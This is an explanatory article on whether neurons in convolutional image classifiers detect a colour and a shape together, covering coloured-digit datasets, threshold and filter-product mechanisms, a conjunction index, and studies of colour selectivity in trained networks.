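# Neurons that detect a colour and a shape together in convolutional networks

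## What is a neuron that needs both a colour and a shape?

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, its response, which is high when the part of the image it receives contains a particular pattern. The pattern may be a colour, an edge, a texture or a piece of a figure. Some neurons appear to respond only when two of these occur together, for example the colour pink and a stroke that curves to the right. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often start by having a computer adjust an image until the neuron's response is as high as possible, then look at the result.

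In an invented but typical example, a small network has learned to classify coloured handwritten digits, and every 5 it trained on was pink. For one of its neurons, the adjusted image shows a pink arc that bulges to the right, much like the lower bowl of a 5. The neuron may need both properties, in which case it does not respond to a green arc or a straight pink line. Each property may instead merely help, so that a green arc produces a moderate response and a pink arc a larger one. Or the neuron may detect the digit 5, and the arc is the part of the 5 that happens to appear in the image.

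The readings predict different responses to a green 5. A neuron that needs both properties gives no response, a neuron that each property helps gives a weaker one, and a detector of the shape of a 5 responds as before. This tests how the colour and the arc combine. A pink 3 tests how much of the figure the neuron requires, because its lower bowl can be nearly the same stroke as that of a 5. Any neuron that responds to pink arcs will respond to it, whether or not it needs both properties, while a detector of 5s should not. A neuron that required both pink and the whole outline of a 5 could fairly be labelled "pink 5", but a pink arc in a picture is not enough by itself to show that a neuron does this.

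### From pixels to a response

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. A pink pixel has a high value in the red channel and middling values in the other two, whereas a white pixel has high values in all three, so a high red value alone does not distinguish pink from white.

A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, say three by three, with a separate set of weights for each colour channel (27 weights in all). The network places the filter at every position in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. This sum can depend on both colour and shape. If the weights along a curved line are positive for red and negative for green, a pink curve along that line gives a higher sum than a white curve or a pink stroke that misses most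 of the line.

The grid of outputs that one filter produces is also called a channel, and a neuron is a single position in that grid. All the neurons in a channel share their weights and respond to the same pattern in different places, so people often loosely call the channel "the neuron". *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes the two and uses whole channels for most of its pictures.

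The receptive field of a neuron is the patch of the image whose pixels can affect its response. With three-by-three filters, it is three pixels wide in the first layer, five in the second and seven in the third, and it grows faster if the network shrinks its grids between layers. Images in the standard dataset of handwritten digits are 28 pixels wide, so an early neuron's receptive field cannot cover a whole 5. The neuron can detect at most a shape fragment, such as an arc, a corner or a stroke end, which several digits may share. *Neuron Interpretation*, a page of course notes, reports that in early work on handwritten digits, the optimised pictures for early neurons showed lines and curves, while those for late neurons showed entire digits.

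The arithmetic inside a neuron has two steps. First it forms a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias:

pre-activation = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). If the bias is −1.5, the neuron responds only when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5, which is its threshold. *NeuroView* (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) describes the layers of a deep network in this general form, with linear operations followed by a single nonlinear one. Whether one property is enough to produce a response depends largely on the threshold.

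Researchers use two kinds of picture as evidence about a neuron. Dataset examples are real images from a dataset that excite the neuron strongly. An optimised image is an artificial picture that a computer makes by changing pixels step by step to raise the neuron's response, a method called feature visualisation. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a study of features in the image classifier InceptionV1, dataset examples show how a neuron behaves on the kind of data the network was built for, while feature visualisation helps to isolate what causes the response. Using both in this way works best when the dataset contains the causes in many combinations, which datasets of coloured digits often do not.

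### Coloured digits

MNIST is a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Researchers colour the images so that they can set exactly how strongly colour and digit are correlated, which they can't do with photographs.

In the most common version, each digit has its own colour. *REPAIR* (2019) draws the colour of each image from a distribution that depends on the digit. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) does the same with ten mean colours and varies the variance around them from 0.02, where colour predicts the digit most reliably, to 0.05, where it predicts it least reliably. It gives each test image one of the ten mean colours at random. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) colours the background instead of the ink, and gives each digit its assigned colour only with a chosen probability. The location of the colour matters for a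 neuron that combines colour and shape, such as one that detects a pink arc. With coloured ink, the pink is in the same pixels as the arc, while with a coloured background it is beside the arc.

If every 5 in the training set is pink and no other digit is, a neuron that detects pink, one that detects 5s and one that detects pink 5s can all respond to exactly the same training images. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, point out that colour and label are then indistinguishable to a model that receives the data only through its loss, the error score that training reduces. Removing the colour information from such a network's internal representation also removes the digit information. They address this by using a second set of images in which colour and digit are unrelated.

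Training also does little to make the network learn the shape. *REPAIR* reports that a convolutional network trained on strongly colour-biased digits did poorly on ordinary MNIST and had learned a representation mostly of colour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes results in which a digit classifier learned colour much faster than shape. This adds a fourth possible reading of the neuron with the pink arc, that it responds to pink and the arc is incidental. It is also a reason for caution about names based on dataset examples alone, such as "pink 5" for the neurons that *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) reports in a network of this kind.

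Parts of digits provide somewhat better evidence than whole digits. A green 3 contains the arc without the pink, and the flat top of a pink 5 is pink but has no arc. So even this dataset provides some evidence on whether a neuron with a small receptive field needs both properties. It can't show whether a neuron detects the pink arc or the pink 5, because every pink arc in the data belongs to a 5. For a late neuron, whose receptive field covers the whole image, the dataset also has no images with pink but no arc, except for badly written 5s.

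Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the other common version, which has two classes and two colours. Their recipe runs as follows:

1. Digits 0 to 4 receive the provisional label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip. This is deliberate label noise, and it means that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time.
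3. The colour follows the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except that it flips with a set probability: 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test set.

Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, more often than shape does, but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, close to what a rule based on colour alone would achieve. A network trained the same way on grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. These networks were fully connected and had no convolutional filters, so the results show what a classifier learns to rely on but are not direct evidence about convolutional neurons.

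This version contains red 5s, green 5s, red 3s and green 3s, though some are rarer than others. One can therefore measure a neuron's response to every combination of colour and shape without making new images.

### Four kinds of neuron and their response tables

That measurement is the two-by-two test. An experimenter records the neuron's response, after ReLU, to an image with both properties, one with only the colour, one with only the shape and one with neither. In the running example, these could be a pink arc, a straight pink stroke, a green arc and a straight green stroke. The table gives idealised results for four types of neuron. Only the pattern within each row matters, because the scale of a neuron's response is arbitrary.

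| Type of neuron | Neither | Colour only | Shape only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either-or neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Colour but not shape" neuron | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A conjunction detector responds strongly only when the two properties are present together. In an additive neuron, each property raises the response separately, so neither is required. An either-or neuron responds fully to either property alone and no more strongly to both. The last row is an example of "A but not B", in which pink excites the neuron and the arc cancels the effect.

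Neuroscientists drew much the same distinctions before anyone applied them to artificial networks. Sripati and Olson (2010), in *Responses to Compound Objects in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, call a brain cell "conjunction selective" if it responds to an image if and only if the image contains a required combination of parts. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, distinguish cells tuned to one variable, cells that add up the effects of several ("linear mixed selectivity"), and cells whose response to a combination differs from the sum of its parts ("nonlinear mixed selectivity"). They stress that a conjunction is only one form of nonlinear mixed selectivity. Either-or and "A but not B" neurons are also nonadditive, so a nonadditive response does not show that a neuron needs both properties.

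A single number helps in comparing tables. The conjunction index, a working measure rather than an established one in research on networks, is

conjunction index = (both − colour only − shape only + neither) / both

The top line asks whether adding pink makes a bigger difference when the arc is there than when it is not. Dividing by the response to both turns the answer into a share of that response. Here are three tables, each in the order neither, colour only, shape only, both:

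- 0, 0, 0, 0.5 gives (0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0) / 0.5 = 1
- 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 gives (1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0) / 1.5 = 0.33
- 0, 1, 1, 2 gives (2 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 2 = 0

The middle neuron is an additive neuron by the definition above, because pink and the arc each excite it alone. But its response to both together is 0.5 higher than the sum of their separate effects, and that extra 0.5 is a third of the response.

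Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic to test whether two risk factors do more harm together than apart. The lecture notes *Interaction 2023* (2023) give an example in which the risk is 0.02 with neither factor, 0.04 or 0.05 with only one, and 0.15 with both. This leaves a surplus of 0.08, which is 0.53 when divided by 0.15. *Assessment of Heterogeneity of Effects* lists this ratio, written in terms of relative risks, as the "attributable proportion", the share of the risk due to interaction.

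The index loses information. A pink detector with responses 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 0, the same as an additive neuron, although the arc has no effect on it. An either-or neuron scores −1. For the "colour but not shape" neuron in the table, the formula divides by zero. A steady background response also distorts the result: a neuron with responses 1, 1, 1, 2 scores only 0.5, even though its response rises only when both properties are present. It therefore makes sense to report the four responses alongside the index, and to treat a value of 1 as the mark of a conjunction detector only when the response to an input with neither property is at or near zero.

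Few real neurons will match a row of the table exactly. In the brain, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that features are almost always mixed nonlinearly to some degree, and *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes a continuous spectrum in which the relative weights of the features vary from cell to cell. Artificial neurons can vary in the same way, because their weights and biases can take any value and ordinary training does not push them towards values that give an exact match. Suppose a neuron gives 0 for neither property, 0.1 for pink alone, 0.05 for the arc alone and 1 for the pink arc. Its index is 0.85. Most people would probably say that it needs both, but I see no natural cutoff between this neuron and one that scores 0.6, so anyone who claims that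 a neuron needs both properties should also report how weakly it responds to each one alone.

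## How can one neuron come to require both?

A neuron can come to require both a colour and a shape in two ways, although a weighted sum only adds its inputs and so seems more likely to produce an additive neuron than a conjunction detector. In a later layer, the threshold can be too high for either property to exceed alone. In the first layer, a filter can in effect multiply the colour match by the shape match.

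### A sum with a threshold

Suppose that a neuron in a later layer receives two signals from earlier neurons, each between 0 and 1. The colour signal c is 1 when the image patch contains pink. The curve signal s is 1 when the patch contains an arc that bulges to the right, whatever its colour. With positive weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, the neuron computes

response = max(0, w₁c + w₂s − t)

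Pink alone gives w₁ − t, the arc alone gives w₂ − t, and the two together give w₁ + w₂ − t, with zero in place of any negative result. The neuron is therefore a strict conjunction detector when

max(w₁, w₂) ≤ t < w₁ + w₂

The left half of the condition keeps the neuron silent for either property alone, and the right half lets it respond to the pair. If both weights are 1, the threshold has to be at least 1 and below 2. Three choices of threshold give the three sets of responses for which the previous section calculated the conjunction index:

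| Threshold | Neither | Colour only | Shape only | Both | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The weights are the same in every row, so the weights alone do not show which kind of neuron this is. The change from one kind to another is gradual. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the index equals t/(2 − t), which is 0.82 at t = 0.9. At a threshold of 2 or more, the neuron never responds.

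Unequal weights narrow the range of suitable thresholds, because the range is only as wide as the smaller weight. If pink has a weight of 2 and the arc a weight of 0.5, only thresholds from 2 up to 2.5 make a strict conjunction detector. With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron gives 0.5 for pink alone, 0 for the arc alone and 1 for both. It requires pink, and the arc only increases its output. The four idealised types don't include this mixed case.

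Real signals also take values between 0 and 1. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the neuron responds to a fully pink stroke only if the curve signal is above 0.5. With a threshold of 1, any curve signal above 0 is enough. Both neurons meet the condition, but the first requires a much better arc.

The upper limit of 1 is an assumption, because the output of a ReLU neuron has no ceiling. If a broad, vivid stroke can drive the colour signal to 2, then pink alone gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same as an ordinary pink arc. The condition must therefore be applied to each weight multiplied by the largest value its signal can take. That value depends on the range of images, so a neuron that requires both colour and shape for handwritten digits may not do so for every possible picture.

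No threshold turns this neuron into an either-or neuron. With positive weights and a threshold of zero or more, its response to both properties together is at least the sum of its responses to each alone. An either-or response requires another layer, which could, for example, subtract the output of a conjunction detector (0, 0, 0, 1) from that of an additive neuron (0, 1, 1, 2) to leave 0, 1, 1, 1.

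### A product inside one filter

A first-layer filter receives pixels, with no separate signals for colour and curve. Let x(p,k) be the value of the pixel at position p in colour channel k. For a stroke of one uniform colour on a black background,

x(p,k) = M(p) c(k)

where the mask M(p) is 1 on the stroke and 0 elsewhere, and c(k) is the amount of red, green or blue in the stroke's colour. Suppose that the filter's weights have the same form, a template T for the shape times a colour preference v:

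w(p,k) = T(p) v(k)

The weighted sum over all positions and channels then splits into two factors, because T and M do not depend on the channel and v and c do not depend on the position:

Σₚ Σₖ T(p) v(k) M(p) c(k) = [Σₚ T(p) M(p)] × [Σₖ v(k) c(k)] = shape match × colour match

If either the colour match or the shape match is zero, the response is zero, so no threshold is needed. The filter only adds up weighted pixel values, but those values already combine colour and shape by multiplication, because each pixel of the stroke has its value by being both on the stroke and of that colour.

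A three-by-three template for an arc that bulges to the right could have the rows (0, 1, −½), (0, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −½). An arc through the three positions weighted 1 has a shape match of 3. A straight, one-pixel-wide vertical stroke that crosses the whole patch has a shape match of 0 in any column.

The colour match depends on the signs of the three channel weights. The table gives each colour as its red, green and blue values.

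| Stroke colour | Red weight only (1, 0, 0) | Negative green and blue (1, −1, −1) | Negative green only (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pink (1, ½, ½) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A filter that weights only red responds as strongly to a yellow or white arc as to a red one, because all three colours contain full red. If an experimenter tested green as the only "wrong colour", they would mistake this filter for a detector of red or pink arcs. Adding negative weights on green and blue cancels the response to yellow and white, but also to this shade of pink, so a filter for pink arcs works better with a negative weight on green alone. With the template above, that filter gives 3 × ½ = 1.5 for a pink arc and 0 for a straight pink stroke or a white arc. For a green arc the sum is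 −3, which ReLU turns into 0.

Some trained networks do rely on a single channel. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents (networks that choose moves in a maze) to reach a yellow line, then let them choose between other objects. A yellow line on a black background is visible only in the red and green channels. Given a red line and a green line, about as many of the 100 agents preferred red as preferred green, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. The agents that preferred green lines to red lines also tended to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, which suggests that they had learned to find the goal through the green channel. This is only indirect evidence about single filters, because it comes from the choices of whole agents, many of which had no strong preference.

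No single filter can respond more to pink than to both red and white, because the pink in the table is halfway between them and its colour match is always the average of theirs. *Single and Multiple Illuminant Estimation Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives the general rule that, for units that weight the channels of one pixel, the maximum is always at a corner of the colour cube, where each channel is fully on or off. A neuron that prefers pink must therefore be in a later layer. For a first-layer filter, "detects pink arcs" can mean at most that pink is among the colours it accepts.

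A product also differs from an "and" when both matches are negative, because their product is positive. The filter with the negative green weight gives (−2) × (−1) = 2 for a single green pixel at the centre of the patch, which is more than it gives for a pink arc. The two-by-two test with straight and curved strokes would miss this.

Matches of exactly zero are also an idealisation. Suppose the wrong colour still gives a fifth of the full colour match, and the wrong shape a fifth of the full shape match. If the response to both properties together is 1, the response to either one alone is 0.2 and the response to neither is 0.04, which gives an index of 0.64. A threshold of 0.2 would remove these smaller responses and raise the index to 1, so a filter can use both mechanisms at once.

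Trained filters come close to the form that the product requires. In *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) examined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its first layer had 96 filters, each seven by seven pixels. They arranged each filter's weights in a grid with a row for each colour channel and a column for each position, then replaced the grid with the closest one that is a single template times a single colour preference. An arbitrary filter with three colour channels needs up to three such products added together, but the approximation with one worked well and made the network faster. The colour preference can also be grey, with equal weights on all channels, in which case the filter detects a pattern of brightness with no preference for a hue. The result therefore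 shows that the form is common, but not how often it includes a hue.

The negative weights that exclude unwanted colours seem to appear when colour is useful. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, call a neuron colour opponent if some hues raise its response above its response to a black image and others lower it below that level. They trained most of their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Untrained networks with random weights had no colour-opponent neurons. Training on photographs of house numbers, where colour matters little, produced fewer of these neurons than training on CIFAR-10. Randomly swapping the colour channels of each image removed the vast majority of them, but neurons opponent to spatial patterns remained.

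Most colour-opponent neurons in the CIFAR-10 networks were also spatially opponent, meaning that some striped patterns raised their response and others lowered it. We would expect this from a template times a colour preference. It doesn't show that a neuron needs both, because Harris and colleagues tested spatial opponency with grey stripes and colour opponency with uniform colours. They also found neurons in deeper layers that preferred specific hues rather than fully-on or fully-off channels, as the argument about pink would predict.

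### Colour needs ink

On a black background, every pixel outside the stroke is zero in all three channels, so colour can appear only in the stroke. A neuron that responds to red therefore requires a shape in the weak sense that it activates only when there is a stroke, even if the stroke's form makes no difference.

A difference in the amount of ink can also make a neuron appear to prefer a shape. Suppose a neuron counts pink pixels, with a threshold of 9. A pink arc of 12 pixels gives a response of 3, while a straight pink stroke of 8 pixels gives 0, as do green strokes of either shape. The conjunction index is 1, although the neuron only detects whether there is enough pink. The strokes in a two-by-two test should therefore contain equal amounts of ink. Testing a longer straight stroke can also help, since a straight pink stroke of 12 pixels would give the same response as the arc and show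 that this neuron does not detect shape.

When the background is coloured and the digit is white, a neuron that counts pink pixels responds most to an image with no digit, and a thicker arc lowers its response.

### A pink line and a green arc

The threshold mechanism does not require the colour and the shape to be in the same place. Many networks shrink their grids by pooling, which divides a channel's grid into blocks and keeps only the largest or average value in each. After pooling, the colour signal indicates that there was pink somewhere in the block, and the curve signal indicates that there was an arc somewhere in it. A straight pink stroke above a green arc can therefore set both signals to 1. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the response is then 0.5, the same as for a pink arc.

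Such a neuron requires both properties and passes the two-by-two test with an index of 1. But it detects the co-occurrence of pink and an arc, which can belong to different objects. How far apart they can be depends on the size of the blocks and the number of pooling rounds before the neuron. A product inside a first-layer filter is less ambiguous in this way, since the filter applies its template and its colour preference to the same pixels before any pooling.

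An image with a pink line and a green arc would distinguish a neuron that detects pink arcs from one that requires pink and an arc anywhere in the image, because only the second should respond to it. Datasets of coloured digits contain no such image, because all the ink in each image has the same colour. Pink and an arc only occur together when a pink digit has an arc in it, so nothing in the training images favours one kind of neuron over the other.

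Classifiers can also do surprisingly well on photographs by using co-occurrence. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) discusses BagNet, a network that collects features from small patches and cannot encode an overall shape, but still resembled several standard networks in its errors and its sensitivity to image features. This makes it plausible that standard networks often use loose collections of features, though similarity between whole networks doesn't establish what any one neuron does.

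### When training favours the pair

Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies and to the error in the output. This can produce a conjunction detector, as a simplified example shows. The neuron in the example has weights of 1 for pink and 1 for the arc, and a bias of 0, and its response counts as evidence for the label 5. Every image is assumed to cause an error of the same size, so each correction is 0.1.

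- A pink 5 contains both properties. It raises both weights and the bias by 0.1.
- A green 3 contains the arc only, and the response is a mistake. It lowers the arc's weight and the bias by 0.1.
- A pink 7 contains pink only, and the response is again a mistake. It lowers the weight for pink and the bias by 0.1.

If the training set contains pink 5s and green 3s but no pink 7s, the corrections to the arc's weight cancel out, as do those to the bias. Only the weight for pink grows, so the neuron starts to become a pink detector. This happens in datasets with one colour per digit, where 3s and 5s share the arc but only 5s are pink.

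With one image of each kind, the corrections to both weights cancel and the bias falls by 0.1 per round. After ten rounds the threshold is 1, the smallest value that makes this neuron a strict conjunction detector. The green 3 and the pink 7 now give a pre-activation of zero, so ReLU blocks further corrections from them. In real training, errors change size and many neurons contribute to the output, so the example shows only the direction of the pressure. The pressure towards a conjunction comes from images that have one property but the wrong label, and there must be such images for each property.

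A network can learn a label that depends on both colour and shape without having a neuron that requires both before the output. If the class is "pink arc" and everything else is "other", the output neuron can add a pink signal to an arc signal and apply a threshold. Earlier neurons have to combine the properties when one class contains pink arcs and green lines and the other contains green arcs and pink lines. If every score were a colour part plus a shape part, the scores for the two combinations in each class would add up to the same total, so no threshold could separate the classes. Even in this case, neurons that respond to a colour only when a shape is absent, such as "pink but not arc", would work as well as neurons that require both.

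The two-colour digits of Arjovsky and colleagues give a network good reason to contain colour neurons and shape neurons, but their labels don't call for a neuron that requires both. The colour depends on the final label and not directly on the digit, so colour and digit are independent evidence about the label, and the best classifier adds their log odds. In the training set where colour is right 90% of the time, red gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the "red" label (the one usually coloured red), and a digit from 5 to 9 gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the same label. Together they give odds of 27 to 1. A red 3 has odds of 9 to 3 in favour of the "red" label, so the best classifier follows the colour when the two disagree.

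Photographs probably include some classes marked by a colour and others marked by a combination of features. In *Human Processes in Artificial Vision*, Harris (2022) identifies fruits in ImageNet as classes with a characteristic colour, and animals as classes with a characteristic combination of colours and patterns. For animals, a neuron that responds to an orange stripe could be more useful than separate neurons for orange and for stripes, but this grouping does not show that networks learn such a neuron.

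### Colour usually has a head start

When colour and shape predict the label equally well, networks tend to use colour. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained three types of network on simple shapes against a black background, with colour, shape, size and orientation all perfectly predictive. The networks were then tested on images in which these properties indicated different labels. All three types classified almost every image by colour. Two made no use of the other properties, while the convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to its simplicity, arguing that more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to produce a simple rule.

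Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with a colour that agreed with the class in 90% of images. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variation in pixel values and the digit class for 16.61%. Their analysis implies that networks learn the larger source of variation first, and in their experiments the networks did learn colour first, with the digit class overtaking it later. The digit class always matched the label in this dataset, unlike in the version with label noise, so it predicted the label better than colour did. Adding random noise to the pixels strengthened the reliance on colour, and training on smaller batches weakened it.

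How much a network relies on a surface property depends strongly on how reliably that property predicts the label. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the strokes of handwritten digits a texture instead of a colour, and varied how often the texture matched the digit early in training. After further training on strongly matched images, they tested a small convolutional network on digits with the wrong texture. It identified 63.3% of them correctly when the early match rate had been 25%, 12.5% when it had been 75%, and 3.2% when it had been 100%. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that a network favoured a low-level property over a high-level one when both were equally present, but began to use the high-level one as well once the low-level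 one was sometimes false.

The benefit of training with an unreliable surface property does not last if that property later becomes reliable. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added textures, Park and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch with almost random textures classified 30.5% of mismatched images correctly. One pass through data with a predictive texture reduced this to 4.7%. Predicting what a neuron will respond to requires knowing the correlations throughout training, including any fine-tuning.

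All of these experiments measure what determines the network's answer, which can differ from what its neurons respond to. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that information about shape may remain in a network's intermediate layers even when texture determines the prediction. So a network that answers by colour may still contain neurons that detect shapes, or pink arcs. The standard scores can also hide large differences between networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) notes that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same relative score as one with 80% and 20%, though the second is far more sensitive to both.

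Li and colleagues studied the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer of one such network. They kept those neurons fixed and retrained only the final weights, once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour, with a penalty that pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. Three neurons were enough to predict the digit class, and one other neuron was enough to predict the colour. This suggests that the network keeps the two properties separate and combines them only at the output. But the penalty selects the few neurons that are most useful for each prediction, so this method would have missed any neurons among the other 28 that detect a colour and a shape together.

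## Do trained networks contain such neurons?

Trained image classifiers contain neurons that respond to colours in a particular spatial arrangement, such as blue next to yellow. In later layers, the way a network encodes a colour also depends on the shape that has it. It is much less clear how many neurons respond only when both a colour and a shape fragment are present, because researchers have mostly varied one property at a time or measured whole layers instead of single neurons.

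### Neurons that prefer a colour

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, measured how strongly each neuron in a trained network prefers a colour. The network, VGG-M, has five convolutional layers and learned to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each neuron (they count a channel as one neuron), they calculated a colour selectivity index:

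1. Collect up to 100 image patches that excite the neuron most, leaving out any that produce less than 70% of its maximum response.
2. Average the patches, giving more weight to those with a higher response.
3. Find the direction in colour space along which the pixels of this averaged picture vary most.
4. Measure the angle between that direction and the line from black to white, and divide it by 90 degrees.

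If the patches have many different colours, these average out to grey and the index is near 0. The index is 1 when the averaged picture varies in colour but not in brightness.

The index depends on the colour of the background as well as the stroke. On plain red, green and blue axes, the line from black to the pink of the previous section is 19 degrees from the black-to-white line, so a pink stroke on black has an index of about 0.22. The index is 0.39 for the same stroke on white, 0.61 for a pure red stroke on black, and 1 for an edge between red and green. These figures ignore the extra weight that Rafegas and colleagues give to pixels on which the patches agree. A low score for a neuron in a network trained on coloured digits may therefore be due only to pale ink on a black background.

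About 40% of the neurons in the first layer of VGG-M were colour selective, compared with 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. But the layers widen from 96 neurons to 256 and then 512, so the number of colour-selective neurons rises from about 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and 100 in each deeper layer. The network also used the colour information, since converting the photographs to grey raised its error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%.

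A high index does not show that a neuron needs both a colour and a shape. An image with only one of the two properties activates the additive neuron from the first section to half of its maximum and does not activate a conjunction detector at all. These responses would distinguish the two neurons, but both are below the 70% cutoff, so the method leaves such images out of both averages. If the dataset contains enough pink arcs, the two neurons therefore get the same averaged picture and the same index.

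The index can also make a shape detector look like a colour detector. When every 5 in a dataset is pink, a neuron that detects 5s and ignores colour has only pink patches in its average. The problem is milder in photographs. Rafegas and colleagues found that the colours neurons preferred matched the colours common in ImageNet, and one neuron in the fifth layer was selective for ladybirds. Such a neuron would probably have a reddish average even if it responded only to the insect's outline and spots.

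They describe another neuron, in the fourth layer, as a "red-mushroom neuron". Its receptive field is 107 pixels wide, large enough for the cap of a mushroom, so it could combine redness with a fairly complex shape. But the name comes from the averaged picture, and they report no responses to brown mushrooms or to red objects of other shapes, so the name has the same weakness as "pink 5". They left indexes for shape and texture to future work. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, measured colour tuning with synthetic versions of ImageNet images as well as photographs, and described three main levels of colour representation in a trained network.

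In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019) tested neurons separately with uniform colours and grey stripes, as in their later study, and called a neuron "double opponent" if it was opponent in both tests. A neuron that responds only to a colour and a shape together would fail both tests, because a uniform patch has no stripes and grey stripes have no hue.

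In the early layers they examined, all or nearly all neurons were nevertheless affected by at least some grey stripes, which suggests that very few required a hue. However, a neuron that accepts both red and white would respond to white stripes, and Harris and colleagues counted a lowered response as well as a raised one. They also found that narrowing the second layer to a few channels made double-opponent neurons more common there, so a network may be more likely to combine colour and pattern in one neuron when it has few channels.

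### Whether colour coding depends on shape

Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, varied colour and shape together. They showed pictures of 50 objects in 12 hues to five networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and CORnet-S, whose design imitates the visual areas of the primate brain. All the pictures had the same average brightness and saturation, because even a colour-blind network would respond to differences in brightness. In a second set, each object was a silhouette in a single colour. A third set consisted of bars in 12 orientations.

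Their measure compares colours first and objects second:

1. For one object and one layer, record the responses of all the neurons to each of the 12 colours.
2. Correlate the responses for every pair of colours. This gives 66 numbers, which describe which colours the layer represents in similar ways.
3. Do the same for another object, and correlate its 66 numbers with those of the first.
4. Average the result over all 1,225 pairs of objects.

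An average near 1 means the layer represents the relations between colours in the same way for every object. For example, if pink is closer to red than to purple on a hat, it is also closer to red than to purple on a necklace. A lower average means these relations depend on the object.

In the first layer, the average was above 0.98 in all five networks. It fell significantly from the middle layers onwards for textured objects, silhouettes and bars. The decline started at least one sampled layer before the fully connected layers at the end of the network, and several layers before them in AlexNet, VGG19 and CORnet-S. The decline was greater for textured objects than for silhouettes in every network except GoogLeNet. The result for bars is the most relevant to shape fragments, since bars have no internal texture, belong to no object class and all cover the same area.

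When Taylor and Xu shuffled the colour labels of each object, the average dropped to almost exactly zero in every layer, so the high values in early layers were not an artefact of the method. In 100 untrained copies of AlexNet and 100 of ResNet-50, the average fell much less across the layers than in the trained versions, so most of the effect comes from training. The untrained networks also represented colour more weakly than the trained ones, yet kept the relations between colours more stable. This is evidence against the decline being a side effect of weaker colour representation in later layers, which would let small disturbances distort those relations.

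Another possibility was that the networks had learned typical pairings, such as yellow with bananas. Taylor and Xu tested this with a version of ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removes such pairings. The decline was slightly steeper in this network for textured objects and about the same for silhouettes. Colour and shape can therefore interact in a network even if its training images never pair a particular colour with a particular shape.

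The earlier *Conjunctive Coding of Color and Shape in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2019) found the same decline in AlexNet with a larger set of 540 objects in 36 colours. Objects with similar shapes had only slightly more similar relations between colours (correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the layer), so the interaction does not simply follow overall similarity of shape.

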